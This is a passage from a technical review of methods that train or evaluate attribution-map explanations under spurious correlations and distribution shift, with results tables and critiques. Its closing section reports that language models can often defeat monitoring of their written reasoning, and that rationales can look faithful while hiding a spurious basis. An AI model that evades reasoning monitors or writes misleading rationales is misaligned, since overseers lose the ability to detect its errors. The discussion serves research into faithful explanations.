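Zhang, Jang and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. Both were more accurate than the ordinary supervised contrastive loss, with a larger gap on Tiny ImageNet. The new networks also lost less confidence when the researchers kept only the 45% of pixels with the highest map scores. That result is weak evidence of better explanations in general, because both ExCon's training and the test use masked images. The paper uses "distributional shift" to mean changes in the encoder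 during training, not new environments.

The check in step 3 offers little protection against a spurious feature. If a network recognises cows by pasture, its attribution map will highlight the pasture, and the network will still classify the image as "cow" after the cow is masked. The loss will then pull a picture of empty pasture towards pictures of cows. ExConB could help with an unusual photograph, such as a cow on a beach. If the map highlights the beach and the network misclassifies the masked image, that image becomes a negative. But such photographs are rare when the spurious correlation is strong.

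A supervised contrastive loss can also change attribution maps when it is applied to embeddings rather than to the maps themselves. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) trained networks this way and then examined their Grad-CAM maps. They removed pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the class score fell. A faster fall gives a lower result, which means the map is more faithful. On 50 ImageNet classes, the result fell from 0.17 with cross-entropy to 0.10 with the contrastive loss. The similarity between maps before and after adding slight noise to the image rose from 0.38 to 0.61.

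Accuracy fell from 89.2% to 85.9%, however, and the maps for different classes became more alike. The contrastive networks also trained on more heavily altered images, which may explain part of the difference. Arrighi and colleagues add that the cross-entropy maps may be no less faithful, since the test could be more reliable for networks that cope better with damaged images. The share of the map that fell on the object varied too much to show a difference.

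### eX2L: penalising overlap with a second map

In eX2L, a second classifier learns to predict a known spurious feature, which Medina and colleagues call the confounder. For a photograph of a bird, one network predicts the type of bird and the other predicts whether the background is land or water. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute one map from the label classifier for the true label, and one from the confounder classifier for the true background.
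2. Rescale each map to run from 0 to 1.
3. Penalise both networks if the two maps are similar.

The full objective is:

loss = L_label + λ_c · L_confounder + λ_sim · S(M_label, M_confounder)

L_label and L_confounder are the two classification losses, S measures the similarity of the maps, and the two λ values weight the terms. The researchers tried eleven similarity measures and fully evaluated five. The method has no positive pairs, so it is contrastive only in the loose sense that it pushes explanations apart.

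The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, for two of the five versions. Spawrious consists of computer-generated photographs of dogs. Each breed appears with particular backgrounds, which change at test time.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1% | 23.7% | 39.6% | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 85.4% | 80.9% | 87.6% | 55.4% |
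| Group DRO | 63.8% | 86.0% | 84.1% | 90.3% | 54.4% |
| eX2L, absolute difference | 67.6% | 87.5% | 82.6% | 88.1% | 66.3% |
| eX2L, cosine similarity | 66.2% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 87.7% | 64.3% |

The comparison with ERM exaggerates the effect of the attribution maps. ERM trained on random batches, while eX2L drew equally from every combination of label and confounder. On Colored MNIST, equal sampling makes colour match the label only 50% of the time, while shape still matches it 75% of the time. ERM trained on such batches should therefore favour shape even without the maps, but the paper does not report this baseline.

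In the researchers' screening runs, accuracy depended heavily on how batches were sampled. With random batches, the best of the eleven similarity measures reached a worst-group validation accuracy of 22% on Colored MNIST and 53% on Waterbirds. With equal sampling, the measures scored between 55% and 68% on Colored MNIST and between 80% and 86% on Waterbirds. The map penalty therefore did not remove either spurious feature by itself.

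Group DRO is a fairer comparison because it used the same equal sampling. The better of the two eX2L versions beats it by about 4 points on Colored MNIST and 1.5 on Waterbirds, ties with it on CelebA, and trails it by about 2 points on the easy Spawrious task.

The 12-point lead on the hard task is the most impressive result, but the standard deviation there was 8.7 points, and another eX2L version scored only 38.0%. The lead over Group DRO shrank to 2.8 points with a stronger network, ConvNeXt-Base. Computing the maps roughly doubles the training time.

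There is some evidence that eX2L changes the label classifier's embeddings as well as its maps. Medina and colleagues measured the distance between the average embeddings for land and water backgrounds on Waterbirds. It was 143.9 for ERM, 128.4 for Group DRO and 20.2 for eX2L. The distance for eX2L is much smaller, although, as with SCIL, even equal averages would not prove independence.

### When the spurious feature covers the object

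eX2L assumes that the label and the confounder occupy different regions, like a bird and the water behind it. In Colored MNIST they share a region, because the colour is on the digit. A classifier that uses shape and one that predicts colour must both rely on the digit's pixels. If both classifiers' attribution maps cover the whole digit, the penalty is at its highest even though the label classifier is using the right feature.

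The penalty can be zero even when the label classifier uses the confounder. If the confounder is a digit's colour, the label classifier could read it from the top half of the digit while the confounder classifier reads it from the bottom half. Their maps would not overlap, but both would depend on colour. The same can happen with stained tissue, where the stain is visible everywhere on the slide, and with a large background such as water, where the two classifiers can examine different patches. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the label classifier ignores the confounder.

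Medina and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem for CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the confounder is gender. Both classifiers use the area around the hair, so some overlap is legitimate. They suggest that measures such as cosine similarity tolerate partial overlap better than a pixel-by-pixel difference and recommend choosing a measure that suits the confounder. A more tolerant measure may do less damage to a correct classifier, but it still cannot distinguish colour from shape at the same position.

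Another method that trains on maps has a similar limit. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to find the region that corresponds to a general word such as "bird". Their method, SupER, trains one part of the embedding to rely on that region and another part to rely on the rest of the image, then predicts from the first part only. On a version of Waterbirds where every training bird had its expected background, SupER reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 48.8% for CLIP after further training on that dataset.

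This guidance helps much less when the spurious feature is inside the region. On coloured digits, Liu and colleagues found that SupER combined with Just Train Twice scored 84.4%, against 83.3% for Just Train Twice alone, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On photographs of faces in which age correlated with gender, SupER scored 62.8% on the rare combinations of age and gender, and Correct-n-Contrast scored 63.1%.

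*From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct test of features that cover the whole image, comparing two penalties. An older method, Right for the Right Reasons, penalises a network for relying on pixels that someone has marked as spurious. The paper's own method, RR-ClArC, does not use the feature's position in the image. It finds the direction in which a late layer's average activations differ between images with and without the spurious feature. It then retrains the later layers with a penalty on any change in the output when the activations move in that direction.

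The table gives accuracy for one network, VGG-16, on test images that contain the spurious feature. The researchers added the first three features to the images of one class, but the collars were already in the photographs.

| Spurious feature | Where it appears | No correction | Penalty on pixels | Penalty on a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of hand X-rays | Whole image | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% |
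| Hidden digital message in skin images | Whole image | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.0% |
| Timestamp on photographs | One area | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% |
| Collar in portraits, with hair colour as the label | One area | 82.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% |

For brightness, the marked region is the whole image, including the bones that the network needs, and the penalty on pixels did not help. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that such penalties work only for features confined to one area. Their results for the hidden message don't fully support this, since the penalty on pixels helped there about as much as it did for the timestamp. But penalising a direction worked better than penalising pixels in all four cases, and by 28 points for brightness.

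A direction can represent brightness or a colour shift even when the feature covers the object. Like eX2L, RR-ClArC still needs labels showing which images contain the feature. It can also suppress useful information that lies in the same direction. When the researchers removed the hidden message's influence from a ResNet-18, accuracy on clean skin images fell from 81.8% to 78.5%.

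## Do the explanations stay faithful when the environment changes?

By the usual measure, attribution maps often become less faithful in new environments, and training them to be more consistent can reduce their faithfulness further. In the most direct test so far, a contrastive loss on maps removed most of their inconsistency but also halved their fidelity. These results call for caution because the measures rely on giving the network damaged inputs unlike any in its training data.

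### Fidelity at new camera locations

Li and colleagues used Terra Incognita, a set of about 11,000 wildlife photographs from four camera locations that differ in background, lighting and viewpoint. They trained a ResNet-50 on three locations and tested it on the fourth, with each location serving once as the test. They then computed Grad-CAM maps and measured fidelity as follows:

1. Blur the photograph until the fine detail disappears.
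2. Put the original pixels back in order, starting with those the map ranks highest.
3. After each step, record the network's score for the correct class, rescaled so that the whole photograph scores 1.
4. Plot the scores and take the area under the curve.

A map that ranks the important pixels first brings the score back quickly, so the area is larger. The table shows two made-up maps.

| Pixels restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
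|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a good map | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Score with a poor map | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

The next table gives the measured fidelity, averaged over the four locations.

| Training | Training locations | New location | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.778 | 0.584 | 0.194 |
| Group DRO | 0.742 | 0.597 | 0.145 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.612 | 0.520 | 0.092 |

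With ordinary training (ERM), fidelity fell by a quarter. Li and colleagues conclude that the two methods designed for new environments, invariant risk minimisation and Group DRO, do even worse than ERM on explanations. Their averages support this only for invariant risk minimisation, since Group DRO has slightly higher fidelity than ERM in new locations. Invariant risk minimisation has the smallest fall but also the lowest fidelity in both columns, so a small fall is not evidence of a good explanation.

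The network's errors may account for part of the fall. ERM correctly classified only 46.1% of the photographs from new locations. When a network gives the correct class a low score even for the whole photograph, rescaling that score to 1 magnifies every small fluctuation along the way.

A second task used tables of numbers. The network predicted how much of each patch of land was urban in 2010 from nine attributes, including population and earlier urban cover, and the environments were nine regions of the world. Li and colleagues compared each attribute's importance in the explanations with its importance in models that experts had checked. The cosine similarity averaged 0.535 in the training regions and −0.113 in new ones. This similarity measures plausibility, not faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should disagree with the experts if the network relies on the wrong attribute in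 a new region.

### How DRE works

To make explanations more robust, Li and colleagues designed Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE). Ideally, the map of a photograph would stay the same if the camera had stood somewhere else. Nobody has such pairs of photographs, so DRE uses blends:

1. Take two photographs of the same class from different environments, and compute the map of each.
2. Blend the photographs, for instance 90% of one and 10% of the other.
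3. Blend the two maps in the same proportions.
4. Compute the map of the blended photograph, and penalise its distance from the blended map.

The full objective is:

loss = L_label + λ · D[g(τx + (1 − τ)x′), τg(x) + (1 − τ)g(x′)] + γ · (‖g(x)‖ + ‖g(x′)‖)

- L_label is the ordinary classification loss.
- x and x′ are the two photographs, and g(x) is the map of x.
- τ is the share of x in the blend. The program draws it at random, and in about two-thirds of cases one photograph makes up more than 90% of the blend.
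- D is a distance between two maps.
- ‖g(x)‖ is the sum of the absolute values in a map, so the last term favours maps that highlight little.
- λ and γ set the strength of the two penalties.

DRE uses no negatives, so it is not a contrastive method. It requires a label for the environment each photograph came from, but the spurious feature doesn't have to be identified. It also works when objects appear in different places. If one coyote stands on the left and the other on the right, the blended map highlights both positions, and neither original map has to change.

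However, the penalty does not distinguish spurious features from genuine ones. Suppose a network recognises coyotes by the branches at each location. Its map of each photograph highlights the branches, so a blend of two maps highlights both sets, and the network's map of the two photographs blended together can match that exactly. The argument for DRE therefore depends on its results.

### CGC and DRE in new environments

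Li and colleagues compared DRE with CGC and Mixup. CGC is the contrastive method that matches an image's map to that of its altered copy and pushes the maps of different images apart. Mixup trains on blends of random images and their labels. The table gives averages over the test environments of Terra Incognita and of VLCS, the four photo collections on which SCIL did not help.

| Method | Terra: inconsistency | Terra: fidelity | Terra: accuracy | VLCS: inconsistency | VLCS: fidelity | VLCS: accuracy |
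|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.000 | 0.584 | 46.1% | 1.000 | 0.819 | 77.5% |
| Group DRO | 0.992 | 0.597 | 43.2% | 0.956 | 0.766 | 76.7% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.967 | 0.520 | 47.6% | 0.918 | 0.760 | 78.5% |
| Mixup | 0.982 | 0.486 | 47.9% | 0.995 | 0.735 | 77.4% |
| CGC | 0.387 | 0.298 | 47.8% | 0.956 | 0.632 | 76.1% |
| DRE | 0.221 | 0.644 | 53.0% | 0.286 | 0.840 | 79.5% |

Inconsistency is the distance that DRE penalises, measured on blends of photographs from the training and test environments and rescaled so that ERM averages 1. DRE should score well because it trains on this distance. CGC's large improvement at the camera locations is more informative because CGC does not train on it. On VLCS, though, CGC hardly changed inconsistency.

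CGC lowered fidelity in all eight test environments and had the lowest fidelity of the six methods in each. Pillai and colleagues, who designed it, had found the opposite on ImageNet, where revealing pixels in the order of the map gave a slightly higher average score after CGC. The two teams scored the test differently and used different photographs, so only the direction of the change can be compared. CGC may have lowered fidelity here because it treats every other image in the batch as a negative. Two animals that walk past a fixed camera along the same path should have similar maps, but CGC pushes those maps apart.

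Lower fidelity did not mean lower accuracy. At the camera locations, CGC was on average 1.7 points more accurate than ERM, with gains at three locations and a loss at the fourth. Among the five methods other than DRE, those with higher fidelity were generally less accurate at these locations, but there was no such pattern on VLCS. Fidelity is therefore a poor guide to which of these networks will classify best in a new environment.

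DRE had the highest average fidelity and accuracy on both datasets. It was more accurate than ERM by 0.2 to 14.3 points, depending on the camera location, but its fidelity in new locations (0.644) was still well below ERM's fidelity in the training locations (0.778). The accuracies for ERM, Group DRO, invariant risk minimisation and Mixup came from an earlier study by other researchers, which makes small differences less reliable. In the urban land task, DRE raised the similarity with expert-checked models in new regions from −0.113 to 0.471 and cut the prediction error by 18.5%. With VOC2007, one of the VLCS collections, as the test environment, training took 33 minutes with DRE, 29 with CGC and 18 with ERM.

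Li and colleagues also applied two attribution methods not used in training to the DRE network. In their example photographs, the resulting maps also showed the animal's outline more clearly and the branches less clearly. They published only pictures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Why a blank map looks consistent

A map that highlights nothing is the same in every environment, so the loss that measures inconsistency can reward a network for producing weaker maps, whatever features it uses. Li and colleagues tested each part of DRE separately with VOC2007 as the test environment.

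| Training | Inconsistency | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.000 | 0.758 | 74.6% |
| Consistency penalty only | 0.909 | 0.756 | 78.1% |
| Sparsity penalty only | 0.364 | 0.698 | 71.2% |
| Both | 0.773 | 0.772 | 80.2% |

Training with only the sparsity penalty gave by far the best consistency score of the four methods, although the penalty never compares two maps. It also gave the lowest fidelity and accuracy, so choosing a method by its consistency score would mean choosing the worst one. If D is the absolute difference between maps, halving every value in every map halves the measured inconsistency without changing which regions are highlighted.

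Used alone, the consistency penalty raised accuracy by 3.5 points but left fidelity unchanged and improved consistency only a little. The gain in accuracy may therefore come from some other effect of training on blends, not from better explanations.

The paper also reports two different consistency scores for DRE on VOC2007, 0.773 in this experiment and 0.229 in the main comparison. ERM scores 1.000 here and 1.120 there, so the scales differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. Relative to ERM, DRE reduced inconsistency by 23% in this experiment and by 80% in the main comparison. DRE's accuracy is 80.2% in both, so the doubt is about how much it improves consistency.

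### Stability under noise

Arrighi and colleagues found that supervised contrastive training improved the pixel-removal score and the stability of maps on ImageNet. They also tested the triplet loss and a second dataset. The pixel-removal score is the area under the curve of the class score as pixels are removed, so lower is better. Stability is measured under slight noise, and higher is better. The last column compares one image's maps for two classes, and these maps should differ.

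| Dataset and loss | Accuracy | Pixel removal | Stability | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (50 classes), cross-entropy | 89.2% | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet, supervised contrastive | 85.9% | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, triplet | 82.6% | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 95.3% | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive | 94.8% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.006 |
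| CIFAR-10, triplet | 94.7% | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.001 |

The supervised contrastive loss did best on pixel removal on both datasets, but it improved stability by a large margin only on ImageNet. The triplet loss also pulls examples of the same class together, yet on ImageNet it did slightly worse than cross-entropy on pixel removal and no better on stability. Contrastive training therefore does not always bring these benefits.

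The supervised contrastive training used heavier data augmentation, including random colour changes and blurring on ImageNet, which may explain some of the gain in stability. A network that has learned to ignore such changes should react less to slight noise, regardless of the training loss.

The area under the falling score also depends on the starting score. If one network starts with a confidence of 0.9 and another with 0.6, and both lose the same fraction of their confidence at every step, the second network's area is a third smaller, although its map is no better. Li and colleagues' rescaling avoids this problem but magnifies fluctuations when the original score is low.

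A comparison with a second method, Eigen-CAM, casts more doubt on what pixel removal measures. Eigen-CAM extracts the dominant pattern from a late layer and does not use the class score, so its maps contain no direct information about how the classifier reached its answer. Yet for the cross-entropy networks it scored 0.18 on ImageNet and 0.36 on CIFAR-10, almost the same as Grad-CAM. A map can apparently do well on this test by highlighting the most prominent object.

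The two methods also gave opposite results for overlap with the object. When the researchers switched from cross-entropy to the supervised contrastive loss on ImageNet, the share of the highlighted area that fell on the object rose from 0.63 to 0.68 with Grad-CAM but fell from 0.71 to 0.68 with Eigen-CAM. None of these experiments included a new environment, and slight random noise is more like the effect of using a grainier camera than of moving to a new hospital.

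### The test is also a distribution shift

Deleting part of an input removes information but also produces an input unlike those in the training data, so either effect could be responsible if the score falls. Two studies of graph networks have examined this problem closely.

In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026; not the team behind CIGA) start from the method many programs use to find an explanatory subgraph. These programs give every edge a weight between 0 and 1, feed the weighted graph to the network and adjust the weights according to its output. But the network was trained on graphs in which each edge is either present or absent.

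The researchers trained a network to distinguish graphs containing a house from graphs containing a cycle, then changed the graphs' edge weights by hand. The network stayed accurate only when all the weights were close to 1. In one example, they gave the true motif's edges a weight of 0.9 and the rest 0.3, much as a good explanation would, and the network misclassified a graph it had previously classified correctly. Judging an explanation by the network's prediction can therefore make a correct explanation look wrong.

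The proposed remedy, STORE, trains a copy of the network on both the original graphs and weighted versions of them. It gives high random weights to the edges in the current explanation and low ones to the rest, then uses the copy to look for a better explanation. Three rounds or fewer are usually enough. Combined with five existing explanation methods on five datasets, STORE improved the match with the true subgraph in 23 of 25 cases. With one of those methods, PGExplainer, the score on a set of molecules rose from 0.533 to 0.774 (chance is 0.5), although results varied widely between runs.

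However, the resulting explanation describes the copy, which has learned to classify graphs in which the chosen edges carry the most weight. The copy may depend on those edges even if the original network did not. Chen and colleagues prove that the two networks almost surely share an explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy and each label has a unique explanation that does not change when more of the graph is added. A spurious correlation can break the uniqueness condition. If every house in the data comes with a hexagon, either shape is enough to predict the label, so the original network could use one and the copy the other.

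In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the weights themselves. As in GSAT, the weights multiply from layer to layer, so a weight of 0.5 would leave an eighth of the signal after three layers in a network that only passed messages on. Even when the researchers used the true explanations, which ruled out a poor subgraph as the cause, the network's internal representation shifted.

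They replace weakening with noise. For a message m, the network receives:

√ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε

Here ε is a vector of the same length as m in a random direction, and ρ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the original message). The average squared length is the same for every ρ, so lowering ρ removes information from the message without making it weaker.

The table shows how much the original prediction worsened in two tasks about rings in molecules when the researchers kept either the true explanation or a random set of edges of the same size.

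| Task | Edges preserved | Weakening the others | Adding noise to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | True explanation | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Rings-Count | Random | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | True explanation | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Rings-Max | Random | 0.48 | 0.13 |

On the first task, weakening edges did nearly as much damage with the true explanation as with a random one, so the test barely distinguished them. Luo and colleagues emphasise that noise does much less damage, but the noise test does not separate true from random edges in this table either, because the differences are smaller than the reported variation. A perturbation that hardly affects the prediction avoids the distribution shift but may reveal little about which edges matter. Their full method adds a search for the smallest set of messages worth restoring, and it matched the true explanations better on average than nine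 alternatives, including random selection.

Neither graph study introduced a new environment, but the same difficulty affects the results on wildlife photographs. A photograph from an unfamiliar location is already outside the training data, and blurring it moves it further outside. The fall in fidelity from 0.778 to 0.584 could mean that the maps became less faithful, or that the network performs worse on blurred photographs of unfamiliar places. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

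Retraining the network on damaged images is one way to make such inputs familiar to it. Arrighi and colleagues mention two tests that do this, one by retraining the network and the other by training it a little further. Like STORE, both tests measure a different network from the one that needs explaining.

### Explaining a fixed model under the worst shift

Another approach makes the explanation robust without changing the model. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, approximate a complex model with a simple one, such as a logistic regression or a set of rules. They define fidelity as the share of inputs on which the two models make the same prediction.

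They show with a small example why high fidelity in training can mislead. Two measurements are always equal in the training data. The model's answer depends only on the second, while the explanation uses only the first. The model and explanation agree on every training input, so fidelity is perfect. If the measurements later become independent and each is positive half the time, that agreement falls to 50%. In the same way, "it looks for the shape of a bird" could fit every prediction of a model that looks for water, as long as waterbirds always appear over water.

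Their method, ROPE, searches for the explanation E that disagrees least with the model B under the worst small change δ to each input:

minimise the average over x of max over δ of ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))

The function ℓ measures disagreement. The permitted changes affect only a few measurements at a time. In the example, changing the second measurement alone alters the model's answer but not the explanation's, so the search rejects the wrong explanation.

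Lakkaraju and colleagues built explanations of a neural network using data from one group of people and tested them on another, such as defendants from a different state. LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions with local linear models, and MUSE uses rules. The table gives fidelity in the first group, then the second.

| Explanation | Bail, two states | School records, two districts | Diabetes, two counties |
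|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

ROPE's explanations lost between 0 and 7% of their fidelity, compared with 12 to 23% for the others. The single logistic regression for school records lost none, but it agreed with the network on only 57% of students in each district. Several rule sets, each covering part of the data, were more stable and more faithful than the older methods.

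In another test, the researchers used a logistic regression as the model so they could compare the explanations with the true coefficients. They built the explanations from the second group's data. On the bail records, the error in the coefficients was 2.69 for ROPE and 4.28 for SHAP. This is better evidence of faithfulness than matching predictions, because two models can make the same predictions in different ways.

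ROPE works on tables with a modest number of columns, and the small changes it considers do not represent the different stain at a new hospital. It also does not improve the model's accuracy. If the model relies on colour, a good ROPE explanation shows this, whereas contrastive training of explanations aims to change the model. Such training can change the explanation without changing the model's behaviour, a risk that ROPE avoids.

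### Monitoring written reasoning

Developers of language models have to consider the same risk. These models often write out their reasoning before answering, and developers monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. Google states in a safety report, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training its model directly against these monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that the monitoring keeps working.

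Even without such training, the reasoning may be an incomplete record. According to thezvi, the model's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat the monitoring when it has reason to, though doing so lowers its performance on hard tasks.

Google's policy is a precaution about text, where a model can leave out a detail. A Grad-CAM map is computed from the network by a fixed formula, so the network cannot simply leave something out of it. The policy therefore gives no estimate of how often contrastive training on maps, subgraphs or concepts would hide a spurious feature.

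A contrastive loss on written rationales would be the closest parallel. If it rewarded similar rationales for all pictures of cows, a model could lower the loss by always mentioning horns and hooves, while its answer still depended on the pasture. The rationales would look better and the error would be harder to find. A developer could detect the error by putting the same cow on a beach and seeing whether the answer changes. This test does not depend on the explanation.
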